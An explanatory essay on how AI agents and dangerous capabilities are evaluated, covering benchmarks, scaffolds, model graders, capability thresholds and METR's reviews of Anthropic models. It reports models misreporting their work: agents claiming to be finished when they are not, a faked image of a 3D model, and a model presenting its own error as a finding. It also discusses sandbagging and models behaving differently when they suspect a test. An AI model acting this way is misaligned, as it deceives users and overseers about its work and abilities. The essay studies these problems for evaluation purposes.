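Only 50 of the 782 runs met that standard, but 491 others made some real progress. Pass-or-fail scoring would have treated those 491 like the 241 that achieved almost nothing. Partial credit is particularly useful for judging semi-autonomous agents, because a person may be able to finish a nearly complete project. But R does not measure how hard the remaining work would be. The missing quarter could be a file in the wrong format or a calculation that everything else depends on.

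*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) expanded the test to 77 tasks and extended the time limit from 90 minutes to three hours. In 30 of the tasks, an agent has to reconstruct a scientific or engineering program from examples of its behaviour, and the graders test the reconstruction on hidden cases. The 15 models averaged 0.22 on these tasks with pass-or-fail grading and 0.65 with partial credit.

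| Model | Tasks completed, out of 77 | Share completed | Estimated cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 37 | 48.1% | $397 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32 | 41.6% | $68 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 22.1% | $32 |
| Hunyuan hy4 | 15 | 19.5% | $4 |

The models' ranking depended on the mix of tasks. GPT-6 Astra completed 24 of the 30 reconstruction tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol completed 18. Of the other 47 tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 14 and GPT-6 Astra completed 13.

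Cost also complicates the ranking. GPT-6 Astra completed five more tasks than GPT-5.6 Sol at almost six times the cost, so an equal budget would have let the cheaper model make several attempts at each task. The cost estimates are probably too high because they leave out discounts for text that a model processes repeatedly. Tasks that a model never solved accounted for between 83% and 99% of its total cost.

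Under a one-hour limit, hy4 would have ranked ninth instead of fourth. It needed fewer steps than GPT-5.6 Sol to solve a typical task, but each step took more than two minutes. A time limit therefore measures how fast a company's servers respond as well as how well its model works. Speed may matter to someone who needs an answer today, but it would matter much less to an attacker with months to spare. A limit on steps or money would be more informative for testing what such an attacker could do.

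#### The hidden help of a checker

Agents in the new version often claimed to have finished when they had not. GPT-6 Astra made its first such claim after a median of seven minutes, and 92% of all claims came in runs that never passed. When an agent claimed to be finished, the scaffold checked the work and, if it was wrong, sent the agent back.

This arrangement helps the agent, even though no person provides the help. Without an automatic checker, a user would have to discover that the work was incomplete or would accept it as it was. Scores would probably have been lower if the researchers had treated the agent's first claim that it had finished as final. The 48.1% therefore applies to an agent with a reliable checker, which many real projects lack.

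GPT-5.6 Sol completed 7 of the 46 tasks in the original version of the test and 14 of the 47 comparable tasks in the new version. The extra time probably helped, but the researchers had also repaired faults in the tasks and grading software, which is another reason to compare scores cautiously. Neither version compares agents with people, so the results don't show how much a professional would finish in three hours.

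### Scaffolds, memory and repeated runs

A model's score can change greatly with its scaffold. EconoTimes (2026) reports that on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive puzzles, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the benchmark's standard scaffold but 99.9% with an adapter for OpenAI's own system. MindStudio, a software vendor, attributes the difference to the adapter preserving reasoning between steps.

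If OpenAI's products normally preserve that reasoning, 99.9% is the better guide to what a customer would get. But it is a poor measure of progress over earlier models, which were tested under less favourable conditions. Evaluators assessing danger would also want the higher score, since an attacker would use whichever setup worked best.

Letting an agent reuse experience from other tasks can raise or lower its score. *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 36 research engineering tasks, with time limits of two to 12 hours. When the models could reuse such experience, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average score rose by 0.093 on a scale from 0 to 1, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell by 0.017. Notes from earlier work can help an agent avoid repeating a failed experiment, but they can also lead it to reuse a wrong conclusion.

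Scaffolds also need a way to handle histories that become too long, and one option is to compress them. On SWE-Marathon, a set of very long software projects that Peng and colleagues discuss, none of the 71 runs that used compression passed, compared with 8.9% of the others. Compression may have removed something important, or runs that were already going badly may have lasted long enough to need it. Only an experiment that assigns compression at random could distinguish between these explanations.

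When a test runs each agent several times, its designers must choose whether to report the average score or the best. *Beyond Final Scores* compares each model's average over three runs with its best run. The gap between the strongest and weakest models was 0.237 for the averages but 0.122 for the best runs, so the weaker models could sometimes produce good work but did so less consistently. A user who can run a weak model many times and recognise the best result can therefore get much better work from it than its average.

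Changing the scaffold mostly affected this consistency. GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K2.7-Code gave steadier results in their makers' own scaffolds than in the shared one, but their best scores barely changed. The shared scaffold makes the comparison fairer in one sense, because every model has the same tools, but it can favour whichever model suits those tools. Testing each model in both its maker's scaffold and the shared one would show how much its rank depends on the scaffold.

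### Simulated businesses and campaigns

Planning is hard to test with a set of separate problems, because a good plan depends on what happens after each decision. A simulation can supply those consequences, so testers don't have to wait months for them or expose anyone to harm.

Vending-Bench, which Backlund and Petersson of Andon Labs released in 2025, simulates a small vending machine business. An agent starts with $500 and pays a daily fee. It must find suppliers by email, order stock, set prices and refill the machine. Each action is easy, but the agent must keep track of money and deliveries over a very long run. Its score is the final value of its cash and unsold stock.

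The best model in the original study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged about $2,200 over five runs, while a person who tried the simulation ended with $844. This is weak evidence that the model was better at business, because only one person took part, once, with five hours to learn and play the game. The model was also unreliable, and its worst run ended with less than its starting $500. Some runs failed after an agent assumed that an order had arrived before it had, then pursued increasingly strange explanations for the missing goods.

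Vending-Bench 2 followed later in 2025 with a simulated year of trading and less honest suppliers. The best model at release finished with about $5,500. Andon Labs estimated that the simulation would allow a good strategy to earn about $63,000, though no one had achieved this. The models therefore had a lot of room to improve. Testing shopkeepers who had enough time to practise would show whether people do any better.

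#### A covert campaign without real readers

Anthropic applies the same idea to a harmful task. According to *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, an unofficial summary of the company's evaluation, agents plan and run a covert political operation on a simulated social media platform. In one of the two scenarios, fake accounts pose as a grassroots movement to discourage people from voting. The platform has moderators and opponents who obstruct the agents.

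The score reflects whether the agent can carry out the whole campaign despite these obstacles, not only whether it can write persuasive posts. A model that writes well may still fail because it loses track of its accounts or does not adapt when moderators respond. Anthropic ran the test on a helpful-only model, as in its planning trials. It has also said that newer models with their safeguards on refused nearly all such tasks.

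Because the platform is simulated, the test can't measure whether real voters would change their behaviour. It is also unclear whether Anthropic had people attempt the same campaigns. The test's stated purpose is to find out whether a model would give a malicious person meaningful uplift. Measuring that would require teams with and without the model to run campaigns on the same simulated platform. Such a trial would be safer than most studies of misuse, because nothing the teams produced would need to reach the public.

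An agent may also recognise a simulation as a test and behave differently. This is less of a problem in real settings, but tests there are harder to repeat, and the agent's mistakes can hurt people.

### Human and model graders

Experts are slow and expensive graders, particularly when a single run contains hundreds of actions. Many researchers therefore use an LLM to grade instead, but its errors can change the result completely.

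*AGENTHORIZON* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) tested such graders on recordings of people using computers. People recorded themselves carrying out pairs of similar instructions, and the researchers then swapped the recordings within each pair, so that each showed competent work that didn't match the request. In one mismatch, the instructions specified a triangle in a logo, but the recording showed a pentagon, followed by enough correct work to make the whole look convincing.

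On the harder recordings, GPT-5.5, the best agent acting as grader, accepted 71.8% of successes and rejected 90.0% of failures, an average of 80.9%. Qwen 3.6 27B, a smaller model that received the whole recording at once, had a similar average of 77.6%, but it accepted 93.8% of successes and rejected only 61.5% of failures.

These differences matter most when few agents succeed. If the true success rate is 10%, the GPT-5.5 grader would report

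(0.10 × 0.718) + (0.90 × 0.100) ≈ 16%,

and the Qwen grader would report

(0.10 × 0.938) + (0.90 × 0.385) ≈ 44%.

If the true rate is 80%, the same graders would report about 59% and 83%, so no single correction would suit every agent. Errors should be smaller on ordinary results, because the recordings were deliberately deceptive and both graders did much better on an easier set. But agents can also produce unfinished work that looks finished.

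The Remote Labor Index tests agents on 240 real freelance projects that took professionals a median of 11.5 hours. People judge whether a reasonable client would accept each result. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese press report on the index, reports that Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 16.1% of projects in July, up from 2.5% for the best agent eight months earlier.

AI graders rated GPT-5.5 almost three times too high and Opus 4.8 about two and a half times too high, although they ranked the models in roughly the right order. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted a faked picture of a 3D model. A grader had to open the 3D model to discover that it did not match the picture, and this kind of work is still difficult for agents.

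Budgets and scaffolds had changed along with the models. The newer agents worked with a second agent that acted as a demanding client and sent poor work back. Fable 5 could also spend up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for the others, because its text cost more to process. Its evaluation ended after 218 projects, but even if it had failed all the rest, its success rate would have been 14.6%, above the next model's 8.3%. The ranking is therefore fairly secure, although part of the improvement since 2025 is due to the scaffolds.

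Exact tests are not always a safe alternative to graders. Peng and colleagues describe an audit that compared automatic software tests with an AI reviewer's verdicts. The two disagreed on 1.4% of runs when researchers wrote the tests for that purpose, but on 32.4% when they reused tests from old software changes. Researchers can have human graders check a sample of runs to find out how often their cheaper method is wrong, and whether it is too strict or too lenient.

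### Automatic scores and professional judgement

Epoch AI's study of its own work shows that a high score can be far from an acceptable result. In the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Epoch graded their work against the requirements it sets for its staff. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra came first, meeting an average of 65% of those requirements.

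Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, warn that this result does not mean the work is 65% of the way to automation. The models may have met the easier requirements, and someone would have had to reject or revise every piece of work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then presented these failures as a major finding about the models' abilities. Code that checked only whether the experiment ran and the report was complete could have missed the mistake.

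In the November round, Hong found that Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. An average of 82% is compatible with the study's main finding that no model met the full standard on any task. A model with an independent 82% chance of meeting each of a task's ten requirements would meet all ten only about 14% of the time (0.82¹⁰).

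The choice of tasks also contributed to the stark result. Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task from the October study because Fable 5.1 could already do it most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates that work. "No task" therefore refers only to the tasks that remained difficult, and the published scores understate how much of the staff's work the models can take over.

Hong reports that models also preferred their own output to better human work. This is a serious problem for systems in which one model does a task and another decides whether the result is good enough. It may also explain why agents often stop after a weak first attempt.

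Epoch's standard is whether staff could hand over a task completely. A test of semi-autonomous work could use the same drafts and compare the time an employee needs to bring each one up to standard with the time needed to do the task from scratch. A draft that meets 65% of the requirements could save most of a day if its faults are easy to see, or waste a day if the employee has to find a mistake like the one in GPT-6 Astra's experiment.

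## From test results to judgements of danger

Epoch can tell whether a draft is good enough because its own staff do the same work. Nobody can check a forecast of a biological attack that way, so developers and outside evaluators infer danger from scores on harmless, partial or simulated tasks. The inference needs four premises:

1. The score is close to the best the model could achieve.
2. The people tested resemble those who might do harm.
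3. The tasks are the steps that hold such people back.
4. Success in the test would survive the obstacles of a real attempt.

Most faults in a test, such as a clumsy prompt, a missing tool or a refusal, lower the model's score, so the score is usually a minimum estimate of what the model can do. Leaked answers are an exception because they raise the score. Suppose evaluators would worry about any model that can complete half of a set of tasks. If no answers leaked, a model that scores 70% can do that, even if the evaluators set up the test badly. A model that scores 30% might be able to complete anywhere from 30% to all of the tasks, so a low score is reassuring only if it is close to the best the model can do.

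A high score shows that the model can do the tested tasks, but it is alarming only if likely attackers resemble the people tested, difficulty with these tasks is what stops them, and success on the test would carry over to the real world. If an analyst gives each condition a 60% chance and treats them as independent, the chance that all three hold is 0.6³, or about 22%. That is a weak basis for predicting an attack, but it is a large chance to ignore if the attack could kill thousands of people. The model could also be dangerous in a way the test didn't cover, so the remaining 78% is not the chance that it is safe.

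Low scores have the same limit. Even if 30% is the best the model can do, the result is reassuring only about the people and tasks in the test.

### Is the score close to the model's best?

Elicitation is the effort evaluators make to get a model's best performance, through prompts, tools, budget or further training. A different scaffold can change a score by tens of points, as it did for GPT-6 Astra on interactive puzzles. Routine changes to the testing software also affect scores. Anthropic updated its version of the Virology Capabilities Test so that newer models could use their reasoning settings. Opus 5 scored 0.59 on the old version and 0.55 on the new one, while Mythos 5 went from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. Anthropic doesn't consider these differences meaningful, so a gap of three or four points between two models on this test probably isn't either.

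Refusals are the easiest cause of a low score to spot, because they appear in the transcript. Developers can avoid them by testing a helpful-only version of the model, as Anthropic does in its planning trials. Deliberate underperformance, often called sandbagging, is harder to detect, because an intentionally wrong answer looks the same as one given from ignorance. Training a model not to help with harmful requests might teach it to give vague or faulty help instead of refusing openly. More worryingly, a model might underperform because a low score would change what its developer does with it.

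Evaluators can look for sandbagging by reading the model's written reasoning, comparing its scores with those of earlier snapshots, or training it a little further on similar tasks with known answers. If its score jumps after that training, it probably had the ability already. None of these checks is decisive. Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 at work inside the company found no sandbagging, but the model was also among the best Anthropic had tested at controlling what appears in its reasoning, so innocent-looking reasoning is weaker evidence that it wasn't sandbagging.

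#### Models that suspect a test

Evaluation awareness could lower or raise a score. A model might hold back on a dangerous task, or work harder because it expects a grader to read the result.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, by the LessWrong user cheema (2026), collects Anthropic's figures from automated audits of its models' behaviour. In 32% of transcripts, Opus 5 treated the audit as a test and this affected what it did. The figure was 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2.

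To get these figures, an automated investigator examines each transcript with tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A transcript counts if it scores 6 or more, which means the internal signs of suspicion are connected to a concrete choice. Suspicion unconnected to the model's actions gets a lower score, so the share of transcripts in which Mythos 5.2 suspected a test at all is probably higher than 43%.

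cheema objects that Anthropic's wording leaves even this figure unclear, and that the company gives little or no estimate of how suspicion changes what the model does. The second omission is the more serious one. Suppose a model completes 50% of a set of tasks when it suspects nothing but only 30% when it suspects a test, and it suspects a test in 43% of runs. Its score would be

(0.57 × 50%) + (0.43 × 30%) ≈ 41%,

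which is nine points below what it can do. If suspicion made no difference, the score would need no correction at all. The rate of suspicion alone can't tell evaluators which of these is true.

Comparing runs in which the model suspects a test with other runs wouldn't show whether the suspicion affects its score, because a strange or difficult task might cause both suspicion and failure. Researchers would have to give the model the same tests of dangerous skills in an obviously artificial form and in a realistic one. Anthropic's figures come from audits of conduct, such as whether a model misleads its user, so nobody can use them to correct a virology score. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes, among the limitations of its assessment of misaligned models, the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes.

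#### Better set-ups found later

Even an honest, cooperative model may do better after release, because users have more time than testers to find good prompts and tools. Testers can never show that they have found the best possible set-up.

Evaluators need to estimate what a plausible attacker could get from the model, and they can leave a margin by setting the warning level well below the level of real concern. This works best when the model stays on the developer's servers, because the developer can add safeguards if someone finds a way to get more from it. If anyone can download the model, the margin has to cover every later improvement.

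### Do the people tested resemble attackers?

Volunteers work for an hourly wage, usually alone and for a few hours or weeks. An attacker might have more patience, more money and a team, or might be less capable and less stable than any volunteer. A study's average could therefore overestimate or underestimate what an attacker could do.

Researchers can reduce this problem by testing several groups. Anthropic's lower biological threshold concerns people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. The participants in the laboratory trial, mostly undergraduates, fit that description fairly well. The people who answered Zhang and colleagues' written questions had less training than the threshold describes, while the biologists in Anthropic's planning trials had more. If AI helped all three groups by a similar amount, it would matter less how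 closely the participants matched the threshold's description.

Some evidence suggests that how much a model helps depends on the user. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had some of its own science fellows try to design a harmful agent, with instructions similar to those it gave outside experts. Reviewers rated the fellows' plans only marginally feasible, and the fellows said they needed their own subject knowledge to ask questions that produced useful answers. The outside experts' scenarios were rated largely feasible, but the experts were rating their own scenarios. If the difference is real, a small gain among novices is poor evidence of how much the model would help a team that already includes a biologist.

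Testing AI alone avoids only part of this problem, because someone still has to choose a goal, recognise a wrong answer and do any physical work.

### Are the tasks what holds people back?

Researchers tend to choose tasks that are safe, quick and easy to score, and the hardest parts of a real project may be none of these. Suppose a project has five steps, four with a 90% chance of success and one with a 2% chance. The chance of finishing all five is 0.9⁴ × 0.02, or about 1.3%. A model that makes one of the easier steps certain to succeed raises this to about 1.5%, while a model that raises the hardest step from 2% to 6% triples it to 3.9%. A test of the easier step would give the first model a near-perfect score but would not measure the hardest step, where improvement has a much larger effect on the project's chance of success.

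Anthropic asks specialists to work through the whole process with the model, from choosing a scenario to carrying it out. Those who tested Mythos 5.1 found it very strong at high-level tasks, such as selecting a scenario and planning the logistics, and very reliable at reviewing literature. They also found that it made scaling errors of a factor of ten or more and guessed figures for yields and doses. Its strengths in planning and literature review would add little danger if technical detail is what stops most projects, but could add a lot if most people give up before reaching the technical work.

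There have been too few real attempts to know for certain which obstacle stops most people. Studies that record where participants fail are the best substitute. In the laboratory trial, many failures that looked like poor bench work began with the wrong choice of DNA. The main obstacle can also change, because once a model removes one, the next becomes the limit and evaluators need a test for it.

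### Would success survive real obstacles?

A test usually removes much of what makes a real attempt difficult. Participants don't have to buy restricted materials, hide from the police or work in a badly equipped room. Some never find out whether their plan works.

A test of one real obstacle shows how hard it is to judge danger from test results. Companies that make DNA to order check requests for dangerous sequences. SecureBio built an automated test of whether a model can design fragments that get past these checks and would still work. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 met all five of the test's criteria for one of ten pathogens. Even the lower of Anthropic's two levels of concern requires success with all ten.

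Anthropic doubts that this score, which looks reassuring, shows whether the designs would work, and it plans to stop using the test. The automatic grader may reject some workable approaches, which would make the model look safer than it is, and accept designs that would fail, which would make it look more dangerous than it is.

The best reply to the argument from real obstacles is that an attacker can try again. If one attempt has a 5% chance of success, 20 independent attempts have a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of at least one success. Real attempts would not be independent, because someone who misunderstands the procedure will repeat the same mistake. Each attempt would also cost money and risk discovery. Still, a test that allows only one attempt understates what a patient attacker could do. The obstacles are also partly problems of planning and information, which a model may help to solve.

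### How developers word their thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has said stronger safeguards are needed. Developers define these thresholds in terms of harm, but their tests produce scores, so someone has to judge whether the scores show the ability that the threshold describes.

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds create or obtain known types of weapon and use them, with serious potential for catastrophe. It has CB-2 capabilities if it can do the job of the scarce experts whose absence is now the main barrier to developing new weapons. A well-resourced team with such a model could complete the whole process without recruiting a world-leading specialist.

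OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) explicitly compares models with existing tools. Its "High" threshold concerns whether a model gives novices meaningful help beyond what they could do with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) instead bases its threshold on whether a model's help to attackers with low to medium resources would add to the expected harm at a severe scale.

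| Threshold | Who would use the model | What it would enable | What the wording compares it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with a basic technical background | Making or obtaining known weapons, and using them | No specific tools or people |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | A well-resourced team | Developing and using new weapons | A few world-leading specialists |
| OpenAI, High | People with basic relevant training | Creating known threats | The tools available in 2021 |
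| Google DeepMind, first weapons threshold | Attackers with low to medium resources | Additional expected harm at a severe scale | The harm expected without the model's help |

OpenAI's fixed date avoids the "boiling frog" problem, because the baseline stays the same from one release to the next. An internet-only control group without AI overviews comes close to that baseline, though people in 2026 can also read everything published since 2021.

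Google DeepMind's wording is closer to what society cares about, but no trial can measure it directly. Expected harm depends on how many people would try, how often they would succeed and how many victims there would be. A test can measure at most part of that success rate. For automated AI research, Google DeepMind's framework does use a human standard. It considers whether a model could do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same total cost.

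The CB-2 threshold also uses people as the standard, but there are too few of the relevant specialists to recruit a control group. In one of Anthropic's tests for CB-2, 57 people from the leading edge of the US job market for machine learning in biology designed RNA sequences. Their results are a strong baseline for that skill, but they are not the world-leading specialists the threshold describes, and the threshold covers many other skills.

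### Between CB-1 and CB-2

Anthropic finds it hard to say with full confidence whether a model passes CB-1, so it treats its strongest models as if they pass. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on the two tests of designing long virology procedures, both above Anthropic's mark of 0.80. It scored 0.58 on the Virology Capabilities Test, while experts averaged about 0.22.

None of this proves that an undergraduate could make a weapon with the model's help, and the laboratory trial gives some reason for doubt. But Anthropic no longer needs proof once it has assumed that a model meets CB-1. It adds filters that block dangerous requests, restricts who may bypass them, pays people to report weaknesses and protects the model against theft. If the assumption is wrong, legitimate biologists lose some help, but that probably does much less harm than wrongly assuming that the model is safe. The decision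 therefore depends more on whether the safeguards work than on the exact score.

Whether a model reaches CB-2 is harder to judge, and Anthropic found the answer much less clear for Mythos 5 than for earlier models. It concluded that Mythos 5.1 fell short because the model had weak original ideas, showed poor strategic judgement, was poorly calibrated on technical questions, and made mistakes that take significant expertise to catch. Expert testers had not yet rated any model as comparable to a world-leading expert.

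When Anthropic assessed Opus 5.5 three weeks later, it found no improvement on several of those weaknesses, so it treated the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. It still gave Opus 5.5 the expanded biological safeguards it had used since Fable 5, which has the same trained parameters as Mythos 5 but stricter safeguards. Anthropic's precautions therefore also change at levels other than these two thresholds.

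Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2 in November. The system card passages that Mowshowitz quotes describe the model's strong support for literature review and computational analysis, but also its "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as citing papers with only superficial relevance and overrating the novelty of small changes to existing work.

The argument that these weaknesses keep a model below CB-2 depends on who is using it. A lone generalist might follow a bad recommendation to the end, but CB-2 concerns a well-resourced team, which could hire competent biologists to check the model's work. If ordinary specialists can catch the mistakes, the weaknesses offer little protection. The case for placing the model below CB-2 is strong only if catching them takes someone as rare as the experts the model would replace. The model's poor original ideas are a better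 reason to place it below CB-2, since a team of competent reviewers might still not have a good idea of its own.

The trials may also have understated what Mythos 5.2 can do. The teams reported significant problems with the products and tools they used, which Anthropic says were not necessarily due to the model's capability. A team with better software might have produced a more feasible plan, so the low feasibility ratings are less reassuring than they would be if everything had worked.

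The definitions also change. Anthropic published three versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets these thresholds, between 29 April and 8 July 2026. The August *Risk Report* lists updated thresholds for novel weapons and automated AI research. Developers have good reasons to revise a definition that proves unclear, but "below CB-2" may have meant something different in April than in September.

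### When a test becomes too easy

A test can rule out an ability only if it contains tasks that require the ability and the model fails them. Suppose one model can handle projects of up to two days and another can handle projects of up to two months. If the longest task in a test takes a day, both will score close to 100%, so a similar score from a new model gives no reason to think it is more like the first than the second.

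In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to find an upper limit on the model's abilities quickly. Mythos 5 generally did better than an early version of Mythos Preview, and it solved some tasks that no public model tested by METR had solved. METR could not set an upper limit from the results and said that doing so with tests alone would require more hard tasks.

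METR relied on other evidence instead. The results fitted the existing trend in capabilities, and a small amount of information from Anthropic was consistent with this. METR had also seen the model occasionally misread detailed instructions and, on an open-ended research task, focus on the wrong measures of success. It concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It said a more confident judgement would need more time, more tests and more information from the developer.

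A trend in test results can predict the next model's performance if progress continues as before. It cannot reveal a sudden jump if the tests are too easy to detect one, and this is where a judgement of danger most needs evidence. New tasks help only for a while. Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of 3.6 months. At that rate, if the longest tasks in a set are eight times a model's current horizon, the horizon would reach them after three doublings, or about 11 months.

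Saturation has affected other tests of danger too. On Anthropic's simulated influence campaigns, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored in the range the company associates with its second tier of concern about harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appears to have become too easy and has no human targets. Both reasons are sound, but as a result the high score led to no conclusion, while a low one would have counted as reassurance. A developer can avoid this by deciding before the test what it will do if the score reaches the top of the scale.

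### From testing to the developer's own evidence

For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. It also ran a few of its own tests over ten business days. One was a version of the NanoGPT speedrun with a limited budget, and in another the model had to do open-ended research and write a report.

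This gives an evaluator far more evidence than 38 tasks would. But the evaluator then depends on the developer to choose and report it accurately, and the model's users and critics can check very little of it.

These reviews are also limited in scope. METR (2026) examined whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR stated that it did not intend to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies. Anthropic's system card describes external testing as consistent with Anthropic's own finding that the model is far from replacing the company's researchers. This is a weaker claim than saying the testers confirmed that the model was below the threshold.

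METR then assessed Mythos 5.2 using what it knew by 23 September, and published a summary in November. It judged the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers (METR, 2026). The main evidence was a strong result on the budget speedrun and Anthropic's answers in the questionnaire and interview. METR was uncertain but thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development. The two judgements are compatible, because a model can be much better at making a program run faster without being able to decide which research is worth doing.

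Full automation is also a very high threshold. A model could double the pace of research while people still made every important decision, and a test of whether it can replace them would not detect that speedup.

#### The dispute over AI research

METR went further in a separate investigation, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which it had much more access to Anthropic's internal information. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Such a threshold should come well before serious danger, so a model can cross it while the risk is still low.

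Outsiders can't examine most of the reasoning behind METR's conclusions. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so that confidential information wouldn't speed up other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, and it lists the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have ended the disagreement.

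Mowshowitz accepts Anthropic's decision on CB-2 but disputes its decision to place Mythos 5.1 below its threshold for automated research. Anthropic's stated reasons were that it saw no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress that it could attribute to AI, and that the model was not close to replacing its researchers. Mowshowitz thinks the company collects a lot of data and then decides largely by feel, although he says most of the resulting decisions are good.

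According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly by as much as 3. The main estimate is just below a doubling, but the range extends well above it, and METR and Anthropic may measure acceleration differently. Anthropic could make such decisions easier to check by stating in advance whether its best estimate has to reach 2, or whether a substantial chance that the true figure is above 2 is enough.
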